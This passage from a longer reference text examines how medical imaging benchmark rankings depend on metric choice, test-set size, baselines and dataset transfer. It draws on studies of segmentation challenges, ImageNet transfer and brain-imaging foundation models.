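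In *MedSegBenchmarker*, Borst, Horn and colleagues (2026) tested how often the way Dice is calculated matters with real models. They trained up to 11 networks to outline skin lesions, bowel polyps and parts of the heart, each at two image sizes, and saved the pixel counts for every image so they could calculate Dice in several ways from the same predictions. Switching from pooled Dice to an average over images changed the winner in three of the six settings.

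The rankings were otherwise very similar, with rank correlations between 0.93 and 1.00, but many readers look mainly at which network came first. On the heart ultrasound images, the winner never changed and at most two networks changed places, probably because the heart takes up a similar share of each image. A benchmark has more need to justify its averaging method when the target varies more in size.

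### Challenge rankings under other rules

*Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* (Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known evidence that rankings in medical imaging challenges are fragile. It surveyed 150 challenges held up to the end of 2016, with 549 tasks. The median task had 15 training and 20 test cases. Organisers used 97 different metrics, half of them in only one task, and mostly did not explain their choice. Only 6% of tasks reported a statistical test.

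The team then obtained the detailed results of segmentation challenges held in 2015 and re-ranked the entrants under different rules across 56 tasks. Besides Dice, many challenges use the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from any point on one outline to the nearest point on the other. One stray voxel far from the lesion can determine it, so a common variant ignores the largest 5% of distances. In one task, the algorithm that came last of ten under the original version came first under the variant. Taking the median over patients instead of the mean also changed almost every team's rank in some tasks.

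Rankings also depended on who drew the reference outlines. For 13 pairs of annotators, Maier-Hein and colleagues compared the rankings based on each annotator's outlines. The two rankings differed for two pairs under Dice, six under the Hausdorff distance and eight under its variant.

To test how much the rankings depended on the choice of patients, the researchers used bootstrapping. For each task, they drew 1,000 new test sets from the original cases with replacement, so some patients appeared more than once and others not at all. The winner's first place was stable in only 21% of tasks under Dice, 11% under the Hausdorff distance and 9% under its variant. Bootstrapping is a severe test when there are 20 patients, since each new set contains only about 63% of them. But removing a single patient was sometimes enough to change the winner. In one task, two-thirds of the losing teams could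 have come first if one case had been removed.

Some challenges also ignored missing results, so teams could improve their averages by not submitting their worst cases. Of the 419 algorithms that did not win, 25% would have come first if their developers had submitted only the most plausible results. A fixed penalty for each missing case prevents this.

Maier-Hein and colleagues also found that some ranking rules are more stable than others. The mean gave more stable winners than the median, and so did averaging over patients before ranking, compared with ranking the teams on each patient and averaging the ranks. A stable ranking is not useful if the metric is irrelevant, but readers can learn very little about the methods from a ranking that changes with one patient.

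### What organisers changed

MICCAI, the field's main conference, began using the study's list of design parameters in 2018 and considered a challenge only if its organisers specified at least 90% of 40 essential items. *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* (Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues, 2021) provided free software for showing how uncertain a ranking is.

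*Metrics Reloaded* is a framework for choosing metrics, developed by a consortium of 73 experts through workshops, surveys and rounds of voting. Users describe their problem in a "fingerprint", a list of properties such as how small the target is, whether its boundary matters, and how reliable the reference outlines are. A decision tree then leads to suitable metrics. For segmentation it usually recommends an overlap metric together with a boundary metric, because two outlines with the same Dice can have very different shapes. If annotators' outlines are imprecise, the default boundary metric is the normalised surface distance, which does not penalise deviations within a set tolerance.

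For diagnosis, the guidance adds calibration, which is how well a model's predicted probabilities match how often the disease occurs, and net benefit, which puts the value of finding a patient and the harm of treating a healthy person on one scale. More than 75% of the experts had to agree on each part of the decision tree. The consortium acknowledges that nobody has a method for showing quantitatively that one set of metrics is better than another, so the guidance rests on expert agreement and worked examples.

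*TriALS* (2026), a challenge on outlining liver lesions in CT scans, made progress by giving missing results the worst possible value and ranking teams on both per-patient and pooled Dice. A weakness remained in its main task, where it averaged each team's rank over 11 metrics. One of them, volumetric overlap error, is 1 minus the IoU, so overlap counted more than once. Averaging ranks also ignores the size of the differences, so a lead of 0.001 on one metric can cancel a deficit of 0.1 on another.

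### Evaluation choices beyond the metric

Many segmentation models first give each voxel a suspicion score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a voxel counts as diseased. *MIRTO* (Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee, 2026) studied this and similar choices for four methods that learn from healthy brain scans and flag whatever looks different. It compared the methods on 312 people with brain tumours under 15,552 defensible evaluation procedures.

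Differences between methods accounted for at least 95% of the variation in AUROC over voxels and 77% in Dice, but only 14% in lesion sensitivity, the share of lesions found. Lesion sensitivity depended more on how a lesion was defined, and on how much of it a model had to mark for the lesion to count as found, than on the model. A benchmark that reports lesion sensitivity should therefore publish both criteria with the ranking.

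One apparent advantage in Dice disappeared when Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee adjusted the thresholds so that the methods wrongly marked equal volumes of healthy tissue. The original lead was statistically significant, but it came from how well the thresholds carried over from the validation data to the test data. They also found that a diffusion model's output had its axes in a different order from the reference. This error cut voxel-level AUROC from 0.873 to 0.583 but hardly changed the score for detecting which slices contained a tumour. They call their results exploratory because they developed and tested their procedure on the same 312 people.

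### Margins of error

Even with a perfect metric, a model's score depends on which cases happen to be in the test set. If a model has true accuracy *p* and the test has *n* independent cases, the standard error of its score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the score falls within about 1.96 standard errors of *p* in 95% of test sets. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the margins are:

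| Test cases | 95% margin either way |
|---|---|
| 39 | 12.6 points |
| 200 | 5.5 points |
| 2,000 | 1.8 points |
| 50,000 | 0.35 points |

These margins are a little over half as wide as those for one model in the section on hidden test answers, which came from Hoeffding's inequality and hold for any true accuracy. To halve a margin, organisers need four times as many cases.

ImageNet's organisers bootstrapped confidence intervals for the leading entries. In 2014 GoogLeNet's top-5 error was 6.66% (99.9% interval 6.40% to 6.92%) and the runner-up's was 7.32% (7.05% to 7.60%). The intervals don't overlap, although the errors differ by only two-thirds of a percentage point. With a test set of 200 patients, two models would need to differ by much more for their intervals not to overlap.

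Separate intervals are a blunt way to compare two models that took the same test, however. Most of the luck is in the cases, and both models had the same ones. Suppose model A gets 170 of 200 patients right and model B gets 160. Let *b* be the number of patients that only A gets right and *c* the number that only B gets right. The difference in accuracy is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is approximately

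$$SE_{\text{diff}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If only model A is right about 12 patients and only model B about 2, A's lead of 5 points has a margin of error of 3.6 points, so it is probably real. If the numbers are 30 and 20, the lead is the same but the margin is 6.9 points, and chance could easily explain it. Paired tests such as McNemar's use these counts, which total scores don't show, so benchmark organisers should publish each model's result for every test case or run the paired tests themselves.

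All these formulas assume independent cases. Suppose the 200 scans come from 40 people with five scans each. If the model tends to be right or wrong about all of a person's scans, the extra scans add little. With *m* scans per person and a correlation of ρ between the results on two scans of one person, the equivalent number of independent scans is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

For ρ = 0.8, the effective sample size is about 48, and the margin of error at 80% accuracy grows from 5.5 to 11.4 percentage points. Researchers who bootstrap such data should resample people, not scans.

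Confidence intervals can be wrong. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 95% intervals contain the true score. It compared several common ways of calculating the intervals on 12 segmentation tasks and 12 classification tasks, with 19 trained models for each kind of task. A reliable interval needed from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the task, the metric and the way of averaging. Scores that weight each class equally needed more cases than scores that pool all the cases, since a rare disease may contribute only a handful of patients.

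Some confidence interval methods fail when a model makes no errors on a small test set. If a model gets 20 out of 20 patients right, *p* = 1 in the formula above, so the margin is zero. Bootstrapping also gives an interval from 100% to 100%, because the model is right on every resampled patient. The Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method, gives 83% to 100%. Organisers can easily choose a suitable method once for all entrants.

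### Evaluation noise in medical contests

Varoquaux and Cheplygina compared noise with real progress in eight medical imaging contests on Kaggle, five on disease detection and three on segmentation. They measured evaluation noise as the spread of the shifts in models' scores between each contest's public and private test sets. They compared this noise with the winner's gap, the difference in score between the best model and one at the edge of the top 10%.

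In five of the contests, including those on lung cancer, schizophrenia and prostate cancer, the noise was larger than the winner's gap. In a sixth, on outlining collapsed lungs, models scored lower on the private test set than on the public one by more than the winner's gap, a sign of overfitting to the public set. Only the contests on Covid-19 abnormalities and on outlining nerves had a winner's gap clearly larger than the noise. The comparison slightly exaggerates the problem, because the change in score between two test sets includes noise from both, while the final ranking used only one. Still, the order of the top 10% meant little in most of these contests, and a hospital could have chosen among those models by cost or speed.

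### Small studies and high accuracy

Noise does more damage when researchers publish mainly good results, which may partly explain why larger studies of Alzheimer's disease report lower accuracy. This trend, described by Varoquaux and Cheplygina, was most worrying for the most clinically useful question, whether a person with mild memory problems will get worse or stay stable. But they also found that later large studies did better than earlier ones, so methods have improved.

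Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021) showed in *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* how much small samples alone can distort accuracy estimates. They started from a 2018 competition in which 49 teams tried to distinguish people with depression from healthy people by structural MRI. The teams reached 60% to 65% accuracy on a large independent test set, while many smaller published studies had reported 80% or more.

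Flint and colleagues took 1,868 people from the competition data, half of them with depression, and trained a support vector machine, which reached 61% accuracy. To imitate a literature of small studies, they then drew 1,000 random samples of every size from 4 to 150 and ran the whole analysis on each, with cross-validation that held out one person at a time.

With 20 people, the accuracy ranged from 10% to 95%, and 13% of the samples gave 70% or more. With 100 people, it ranged from 35% to 81%, and only 2% of the samples gave 70% or more. If 100 research groups had each scanned 20 people, about 13 would have found an accuracy of at least 70% without cheating or making a mistake. If journals accepted mainly those results, a reader would conclude that MRI can detect depression fairly well.

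The team also separated the effects of training-set and test-set size. When they varied the training set but always tested on 300 people, small training sets did not inflate scores. Scores were inflated again when they trained one model on 1,254 people and varied the size of the test set. Accuracies ranged from 35% to 95% with test sets of 20, and from 51% to 79% with test sets of 100. A classifier that guessed without using the scans showed the same pattern, so the effect is not specific to depression or MRI.

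A group with few patients should reserve more of them for testing than is usual, or ask other hospitals to test the finished model. Flint and colleagues found that accuracy stopped rising after about 30 training subjects, which suggests that training on fewer patients would lose little accuracy. But that result probably applies only to simple models and faint signals, because the entries in the autism challenge were still improving with more than a thousand training subjects.

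### Claims to have beaten earlier methods

In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined 347 papers on new methods from MICCAI 2023, 126 on classification and 221 on segmentation. More than 80% claimed that their method was better than earlier ones, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers ran a significance test. The median lead over the next-best method was 0.01 in accuracy or Dice. The median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation, so a typical lead in classification amounted to about five more correctly classified images.

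For each paper, the team estimated the probability that the winning method was not really better than the runner-up. This required the published scores, the size of the test set, and how often the two models succeed on the same cases, which plays the same role as *b* and *c* in the paired test above. Papers don't report that overlap, so the team estimated it from other datasets where they had results from many models.

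| | Classification papers | Segmentation papers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a false claim above 5% | 86% | 53% |
| Probability of a false claim above 30% | 58% | 25% |
| Test images needed to support a lead of 0.01 | about 4,000 | about 620 |

The 86% of classification papers in the table were not necessarily wrong, since a paper with a 10% chance of a false claim is more likely right than not. The estimate for any one paper depends on the assumed overlap, but the overall results hardly changed when Christodoulou and colleagues assumed more or less of it. Segmentation papers did better with far fewer images because each image supplies a graded score based on many voxels, while in classification it supplies only a right or wrong answer.

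Larger test sets would solve this problem, but with enough data almost any difference, however small, becomes statistically significant. Varoquaux and Cheplygina therefore relay others' proposal to test whether an improvement exceeds a threshold set in advance. Organisers could set that threshold by asking doctors how large an improvement would change their decisions.

### Whether a dataset can separate methods

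A large test set is of little use for comparing methods if they all do equally well on it. In *nnU-Net Revisited*, Isensee, Wald and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to measure how useful a dataset is for telling segmentation methods apart. They trained 19 methods on six public datasets with the same five-fold cross-validation. For each dataset, they divided the standard deviation of the methods' average Dice scores by the typical standard deviation of a single method's scores across folds. A ratio well above 1 means that methods differ much more from each other than a single method's score varies between folds.

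| Dataset | Labelled scans | Ratio, all 19 methods | Ratio without three weak methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMOS (abdominal organs) | 360 | 4.74 | 4.77 |
| KiTS (kidney tumours) | 489 | 4.35 | 1.63 |
| ACDC (heart) | 200 | 3.57 | 1.02 |
| LiTS (liver tumours) | 131 | 1.32 | 0.63 |
| BraTS (brain tumours) | 1,251 | 1.27 | 0.53 |
| BTCV (abdominal organs) | 30 | 0.94 | 0.65 |

BraTS has by far the most scans but one of the lowest ratios. Seventeen of the 19 methods scored between 90.2% and 91.5% Dice on it, so the scores barely separated them. BTCV has so few scans that the noise is as large as the differences between methods. Isensee and colleagues recommend AMOS, KiTS and ACDC for comparing methods. They note that papers claiming a better segmentation method had tested it on a median of only three datasets, and that BraTS or BTCV often made up at least half of the evidence.

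The last column weakens part of that recommendation. It leaves out three methods from a rival framework, Auto3DSeg, two of which did far worse than all the others on several datasets. Without them, the ratio for ACDC falls from 3.57 to 1.02, so the dataset's apparent power came largely from differences between very poor methods and the rest. Only AMOS keeps a high ratio. However, the ratio probably understates how well a paired comparison could detect differences between methods. Some folds are harder than others for every method, and this shared difficulty counts as noise in the ratio but cancels when two methods are compared on the same folds.

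Cityscapes separated methods well when it appeared. The outside entries in its first comparison spanned 11 points of IoU, and none was close to a perfect score. Medical organisers could run a few existing methods before publishing a dataset, and make the task harder if the scores are all similar.

### Weak baselines

The same experiments tested whether recent networks improve on nnU-Net, the self-adapting segmentation system from the section on preprocessing. Many papers claimed that they did, often crediting designs borrowed from language models, such as transformers and Mamba layers. When Isensee and colleagues trained everything on similar hardware, the transformer networks mostly fell short of the original nnU-Net. For example, nnFormer scored 75.9% on kidney tumours against the original's 86.0%, although it scored higher on the heart data, with 92.4% against 91.5%.

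U-Mamba shows how a weak baseline can mislead. Its developers added Mamba layers to a network and reported better results than nnU-Net, but their network also had residual connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it), which the nnU-Net baseline lacked. Isensee and colleagues retrained U-Mamba with the Mamba layers switched off and found that the gain had come from the residual connections. The version with Mamba layers at the network's narrowest point scored 86.2% on kidney tumours and 89.1% on abdominal organs in AMOS, while the version without any scored 86.0% and 89.0%.

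A new method can also score higher because it uses more computing power. MedNeXt, the best network on five of the six datasets, took between 68 and 233 hours to train on one graphics processor, compared with nine hours for the original nnU-Net. Part of its lead came from the voxel spacing its developers chose. On the heart data, MedNeXt scored 92.65%, and a large nnU-Net variant rose from 91.69% to 92.64% when it used the same spacing.

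Isensee and colleagues include nnU-Net's developers, so they had an interest in the result. They reduced the risk of bias by putting most rival networks into the same framework and using each developer's recommended settings where they existed. But they ran Auto3DSeg, which its developers had recently used to win the KiTS challenge, with its automatic settings. When Isensee's team tuned one Auto3DSeg network by hand and gave it about 250 hours of processor time, its score on one fold of the kidney data rose from 83.7% to 87.8%. The original nnU-Net scored 86.3% after nine hours, and a newer version scored 87.9% after 11. The comparison shows that nnU-Net works better than Auto3DSeg without expert tuning, but it is much weaker evidence about which would score higher if experts tuned both.

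A benchmark can prevent most of these misunderstandings by running a well-configured standard method itself and listing its score beside the entries, as Cityscapes did with FCN-8s. It can also require each entry to state its training time, any extra data it used and how many models it combines. Entrants who claim that one component explains their lead should also submit the same system without that component.

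## Whether rankings carry over to other data

A ranking can be statistically sound and still hold only for the data used to produce it. A hospital reading a leaderboard wants to know which model will do best on its own scans, and a developer may want to know which network is better at interpreting images in general, so both need a ranking that holds beyond the test images.

Freiesleben and Zezulka compare a benchmark to an intelligence test. An employer who uses test scores to choose staff is relying on further assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish several inferences that people draw from benchmark scores, three of which matter here.

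### From a score to a wider claim

Generalisation is the inference from the test images to new images of the same kind. It needs only the three conditions given at the start of this reference, which concern the model and the test images.

Extrapolation is the inference from one benchmark to others. For this inference, Freiesleben and Zezulka require that models perform similarly on the other relevant datasets and problems, and that scores on one metric are informative about scores on other sensible metrics. The claim being made about a model determines which datasets are relevant. For example, showing that a model outlines brain tumours well requires tumour scans from other hospitals, but not photographs of everyday objects.

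Conceptualisation is the inference from benchmarks to the task in general, such as recognising what a picture shows. It depends more on argument than on measurement. The benchmark has to capture the essential parts of the task, the data have to represent its classes, and the metric has to reflect success. ImageNet's top-5 error reflects success poorly. For a photograph of a miniature schnauzer, a model is counted as correct if it names the breed and adds four absurd guesses, but as wrong if it names two other kinds of schnauzer and correctly lists objects in the background.

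All three inferences can be about scores or about ranks, and those about ranks are easier to defend. In the replication by Recht and colleagues, for example, the order of the models held even though their accuracy dropped sharply. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better at classifying images, but not about how accurate they will be.

Two common measures describe how well two rankings agree. Spearman's ρ is the ordinary correlation, calculated on the ranks instead of the scores. Kendall's τ counts pairs of models. If *C* pairs are in the same order in both rankings and *D* pairs are in opposite orders, then for *n* models without ties

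$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Both measures are 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The share of pairs that change order is (1 − τ)/2.

### Rankings that held

Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested 16 networks on 12 other datasets of photographs, with subjects such as food, cars, pets and flowers. The networks' top-1 accuracy on ImageNet ranged from 71.6% to 80.8%. They retrained all the networks on ImageNet with the same settings and then used each one in three ways.

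| Use of the network on the new dataset | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Keep the ImageNet-trained network fixed and train a simple classifier on its output | 0.99 |
| Continue training the whole network (fine-tuning) | 0.96 |
| Train the same architecture from scratch | 0.55 |

These correlations use each network's average over the 12 datasets, which smooths out much of the variation between datasets. When networks were trained from scratch, the correlation was 0.86 on the five datasets with more than 10,000 training images, but only 0.29, and not significant, on the seven smaller ones. Most labelled neuroimaging datasets are also in this smaller size range.

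The correlation depended on training the networks with the same settings. When Kornblith and colleagues first tried publicly available versions, which different developers had trained in different ways, the correlation for fixed networks was low and not significant. They traced this to four training choices that changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point but together affected accuracy on the new datasets about as much as replacing the best network with the worst.

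Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset that matched ImageNet in size but had little else in common with it. They picked 1,000 classes that are not in ImageNet and took 1,000 images for each from a collection of five billion captioned web images. They chose the images by comparing captions with class definitions, and nobody checked the labels. The best model reached about 50% accuracy, compared with about 85% on ImageNet.

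Salaudeen and Hardt then trained six types of architecture from scratch on ImageNot, from AlexNet, the network behind SuperVision's win in 2012, to ConvNeXt from 2022. The architectures ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and a straight line fitted the relationship between the two sets of accuracies almost perfectly (adjusted R² of 0.98). An experimenter who knows the expected order might keep tuning until it appears, so Salaudeen and Hardt fixed the rules beforehand. They adjusted only the learning rate, its schedule and the weight decay, and gave every architecture the same options and number of training runs.

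The line's slope was 0.46, so a gain of one point on ImageNet went with about half a point on ImageNot. Random label errors may explain part of the low slope, because they shrink the gaps between architectures without changing their order. ImageNot's design also can't correct for the choice of architectures, since all six became famous by doing well on ImageNet. An architecture that researchers abandoned because of a poor ImageNet score might have done well on ImageNot, but this experiment could not have found it.

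Moritz Hardt builds on such results in his 2025 book on benchmarks. In a summary published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of machine learning benchmarks, because accuracy figures change even between similar datasets. He says this argument is weaker for recent models, which train on huge collections from the web. Nobody knows how much of their training data resembled the test, and a worse model may rank higher because its training data was closer to it. He proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them.

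### Gains that did not carry over

Kornblith also worked on the study that most directly challenges this picture. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, pointed out that all 12 datasets in the earlier study came from the web, often from the same search engines as ImageNet. They chose six datasets that people had collected to solve a practical problem, and fine-tuned 19 ImageNet-trained models on each, tuning every model extensively. Across all 19 models, better ImageNet models generally did better. Among those above 70% on ImageNet, the trend nearly disappeared on most datasets:

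| Task | Correlation | Points gained per ImageNet point |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Skin cancer in photographs of lesions | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Disease in cassava leaves | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.00 |

A flat trend could mean that the task is too easy to separate the models. That is probably true of the satellite images, where every model above 60% on ImageNet scored over 98.5%. On the retinal photographs, the models had room to improve, but better ImageNet architectures did not improve the results. The winning entry in the Kaggle contest that supplied the photographs scored 0.936 on a measure of agreement with doctors' grades, while the best models that Fang and colleagues submitted reached 0.896. Stronger colour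 changes and geometric distortions of the training images added about 0.03 by themselves.

*BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) found similar results for ecology. It tested 46 public models on nine tasks, such as identifying plankton and recognising individual beluga whales. The models stayed fixed, and only a simple classifier on top was trained for each task. The rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and performance on these tasks was 0.55 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.64) for all models and 0.42 (0.15 to 0.65) for those above 75% on ImageNet, so the drop could be due to chance. Another passage of the paper gives the two correlations as 0.82 and 0.55.

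Stevens estimates that ImageNet puts a pair of models in the wrong order about 22% of the time overall and 30% among the stronger models. Those figures come from using Spearman's ρ in place of Kendall's τ in the formula (1 − τ)/2. Since τ is usually smaller than ρ for the same data, the true rates are probably nearer 30% and 35%.

The evidence closest to brain imaging comes from chest X-rays. In *CheXtransfer*, Ke, Ellsworth and colleagues (2021) trained 16 networks on CheXpert and averaged each network's AUROC over six labels. The rank correlation between this average and ImageNet accuracy was 0.08 for networks trained from scratch and 0.06 for networks pretrained on ImageNet.

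The pretrained networks scored between 0.853 and 0.866, and each score had a margin of about 0.013, as large as the whole range, so there was hardly any ranking to predict from ImageNet. The results for networks trained from scratch are more informative because the scores differed more. InceptionV3 scored 0.866 and MobileNetV2 0.814, a significant difference. Older designs, such as ResNet and DenseNet, typically beat newer ones found by automated search on photographs, and Ke and colleagues suspect that the search overfitted to photographs. However, they trained every network with the same learning rate and for only three passes through the data. Salaudeen and Hardt found that architectures designed for ImageNet often train poorly on a new dataset without some tuning, so the fixed settings may have put some networks at a disadvantage.

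### Cityscapes and other scenes

Fewer studies have tested whether Cityscapes rankings carry over to other data. Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman (2024), in *How to Benchmark Vision Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation?*, fine-tuned ten foundation models on Cityscapes and on ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes with 150 classes. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.56, so 10 of the 45 pairs of models changed order. This figure is imprecise with so few models, but the rankings clearly agree only in part.

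They also trained the models on street scenes from the computer game GTA V and tested them on the real streets of Cityscapes. The resulting ranking was closer to the ranking of models trained on Cityscapes (τ = 0.73, or six pairs of models in reversed order). In this comparison, the content of the scenes affected the ranking more than whether the training images were real.

The method of adapting the models mattered at least as much as the dataset. When Kerssies and colleagues kept the models fixed and trained only a simple final layer on ADE20K, the resulting ranking had a τ of 0.47 with the ranking from fine-tuning on the same dataset, and twelve pairs of models changed order. Many comparisons of brain-imaging models also keep the models fixed because this takes less compute, so their rankings may not hold for a group that intends to fine-tune.

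*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) covers 76 trained segmentation models on four datasets, including Cityscapes. It reports a high correlation between scores on different datasets. A model's ordinary score was less closely linked to its score on images with added noise, blur or fog, so the best model on clean scans may not be the best on poor ones.

### How both sets of findings can be right

One difference between the studies is the range of models they compare. Six architectures from AlexNet to ConvNeXt span ten years of progress and are easy to put in order, while a dozen recent models with similar scores are not. Suppose the correlation between two benchmarks is *r* over a wide range of models, and a narrower selection has only a fraction *u* of the original spread in scores. If the underlying relationship is linear and stays the same, the correlation within the selection is

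$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

With *r* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.25, the correlation drops to 0.46. The lower correlation among the best models in *BioBench* is therefore not evidence that ImageNet becomes less relevant for them.

The narrow range of ImageNet accuracies can't fully explain the weak correlations, though. Narrowing the range lowers the correlation but leaves the slope unchanged, and Fang and colleagues found slopes close to zero on four of their six datasets. The networks that Kornblith and colleagues tested were also all above 70% on ImageNet, yet their ranking still carried over to other web photographs.

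Differences in pretraining explain part of the *BioBench* result. DINOv2 and AIMv2 both score 86.7% on ImageNet, but they average 41.7 and 36.9 on the ecology tasks. BioCLIP 2, trained on pictures of organisms, scores only 80.0% on ImageNet but matches DINOv2's average on the ecology tasks. The *BioBench* ranking therefore reflects training data as well as architecture. Kornblith and colleagues had found that public models with different training histories can break the correlation even on ordinary photographs.

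Fang and colleagues repeated the earlier experiment on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small web photographs, and again found a strong correlation, so their methods did not cause the difference between the two studies. Neither the number of classes nor the amount of training data explained it. The remaining explanation is that their images were less like ImageNet's. By a standard measure of how differently a network responds to two collections of images, their six datasets were further from ImageNet than the 12 in the earlier study.

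Similarity to ImageNet is only a rough guide to whether gains carry over, however. Photographs of cassava leaves look much more like ImageNet than microscope images of proteins do, but ImageNet gains carried over to the protein images and not to the leaf photographs. Fang and colleagues suggest that larger models help most on tasks with a lot of room for improvement.

### What an ImageNet ranking offers a neuroimaging group

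None of these studies tested whether the order of networks on ImageNet holds for brain scans, so a neuroimaging group has to reason from results on retinal, skin, cell and chest X-ray images. The evidence supports avoiding networks that are very weak on ImageNet, but not choosing one network over another because it scores two points higher. That choice is likely to matter less than the training recipe or whether the network is pretrained. In *CheXtransfer*, ImageNet pretraining raised AUROC by about 0.016 on average, more than the difference between the best and worst pretrained networks.

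A sensible group would compare three or four established networks on its own scans, tune each with the same effort, and choose the one that needs the least compute if the scores are similar. The comparison should include at least one simple method that doesn't use a deep network.

Pretraining on medical images does not determine which model is best either. *A Benchmark of (MRI-) Foundation Models to Predict IDH Mutational Status* (Hollet, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to predict from MRI whether a brain tumour has an IDH mutation, which affects treatment. BiomedCLIP, trained on 15 million biomedical images with captions, did better than BrainIAC and MRI-CORE, which had trained only on MRI. BrainDINO, trained on 6.6 million brain MRI slices, came close to BiomedCLIP. The best results within each hospital collection came from a method that used no image network. It calculated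 214 measurements of each tumour's shape, brightness and texture and gave them to TabPFN, a model for tables of numbers.

### From one brain dataset to another

Hollet and colleagues also provide a clean test of whether brain-imaging rankings carry over, because they kept the task the same across four collections of 467 to 619 patients, most of them scanned before treatment. BiomedCLIP was the best image model on three collections, and BrainDINO was narrowly the best on the fourth. TabPFN had the best average when models trained on one collection were tested on another.

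The models ranked differently on a fifth dataset, which had 123 patients, 85% of whom had already had surgery. BiomedCLIP had the highest average AUROC, and the methods based on tumour measurements dropped the most, plausibly because surgery changes a tumour's shape and texture. Only about 12 of these patients had the mutation, so an AUROC of 0.74 has a margin of roughly ±0.17, and the new order is much less certain than the old one. TabPFN's predicted probabilities were still the most accurate, so the best model also depended on whether a doctor needs to rank patients or reliably estimate their risk.

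In functional MRI, model rankings depend a lot on which label the models predict. Ye and colleagues compared eight models, including their own two NeuroJEPA models, on datasets they had not used to choose those two. They kept all the models fixed and trained only a simple classifier or regression on top. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual age in two datasets, and the accuracy for two diagnoses.

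| Model (millions of parameters) | Age, NKI-RS | Age, SALD | Alzheimer's disease, ADNI | ADHD, ADHD-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroJEPA (10.4) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 67.1% | 60.3% |
| NeuroJEPA (2.7) | 0.67 | 0.71 | 71.1% | 54.5% |
| Brain-Semantoks (129) | 0.53 | 0.68 | 67.1% | 58.3% |
| BrainLM (111) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 76.4% | 52.1% |
| BrainMASS (14) | 0.46 | 0.48 | 60.4% | 55.9% |
| BrainHarmonix-F (85) | 0.39 | 0.42 | 69.8% | 53.4% |
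| BrainLM (13) | 0.32 | 0.38 | 56.4% | 58.9% |
| BrainGFM (10) | 0.25 | −0.02 | 60.9% | 55.4% |

The eight models rank in the same order on both age datasets, even though the participants came from different studies. Their order for Alzheimer's disease is largely the reverse of their order for ADHD, with a rank correlation of about −0.7. The larger BrainLM was best at one and worst at the other.

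Much of that reversal may be noise. Each run of the Alzheimer's test had about 46 people, which gives a margin of error of around 13 points, and all eight ADHD scores lie within about eight points of each other. Age affects the brain strongly enough to separate the models, but Alzheimer's and ADHD mostly don't at these sample sizes.

Lane and colleagues found the same contrast with different models. The ranking was consistent across two datasets for identifying what a person was doing or seeing in the scanner, but it varied across the datasets for diagnosis and other personal traits. On four diagnostic datasets, the foundation models could not reliably beat a simple classifier that used correlations between brain regions.

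Rankings also change with the task in larger structural benchmarks. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation*, fine-tuned 21 pretrained models and two untrained ones on 14 tasks, nine of them involving the brain or its blood vessels. Seven different models came first across the nine segmentation tasks, although the labels for two of the heart tasks were still provisional. One convolutional network ranked first for outlining multiple sclerosis lesions but 21st for outlining the brain's arteries. An untrained network came second at estimating age, ahead of every version of the same architecture pretrained on the full data collection.

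Tang and colleagues compared five pairs of models that differed in architecture but shared the same pretraining data and method. The convolutional network beat the transformer in 57 of 70 comparisons. As with ImageNot, the ranking of two general designs carried over better than the exact order of many models, when the designs were trained on the same data.

*NeuralBench* (2026) reports how much each model's rank varies between datasets of brain-signal recordings for the same task. Ranks were least stable for recognising imagined movements and for detecting the brain's response to flickering lights. Adding more datasets to the benchmark moved CTNet, a small task-specific network, past a foundation model into third place overall. *Evaluating the Generalization of Neuroimaging Foundation Models on African Brain MRI* (2026) found that brain models reported to transfer broadly did not perform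 uniformly well on a small African cohort, though it tested them only as fixed models. The failures on unfamiliar datasets that Luu and Tuchinov reported, described in the section on controlled heterogeneity, also suggest that good performance may not carry over to other data.

A ranking on one brain dataset is therefore most likely to hold on another when the task is the same, the patients are at a similar stage of treatment, and the gaps between models are larger than the noise. Organisers can check the last condition by adding datasets. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026), a benchmark for fNIRS, ranked ten models on 22 tasks. A ranking based on five of the tasks had a correlation of 0.78 with the full ranking, but only 3 of the 45 pairs of models differed significantly on those five tasks, compared with 15 pairs on all 22.

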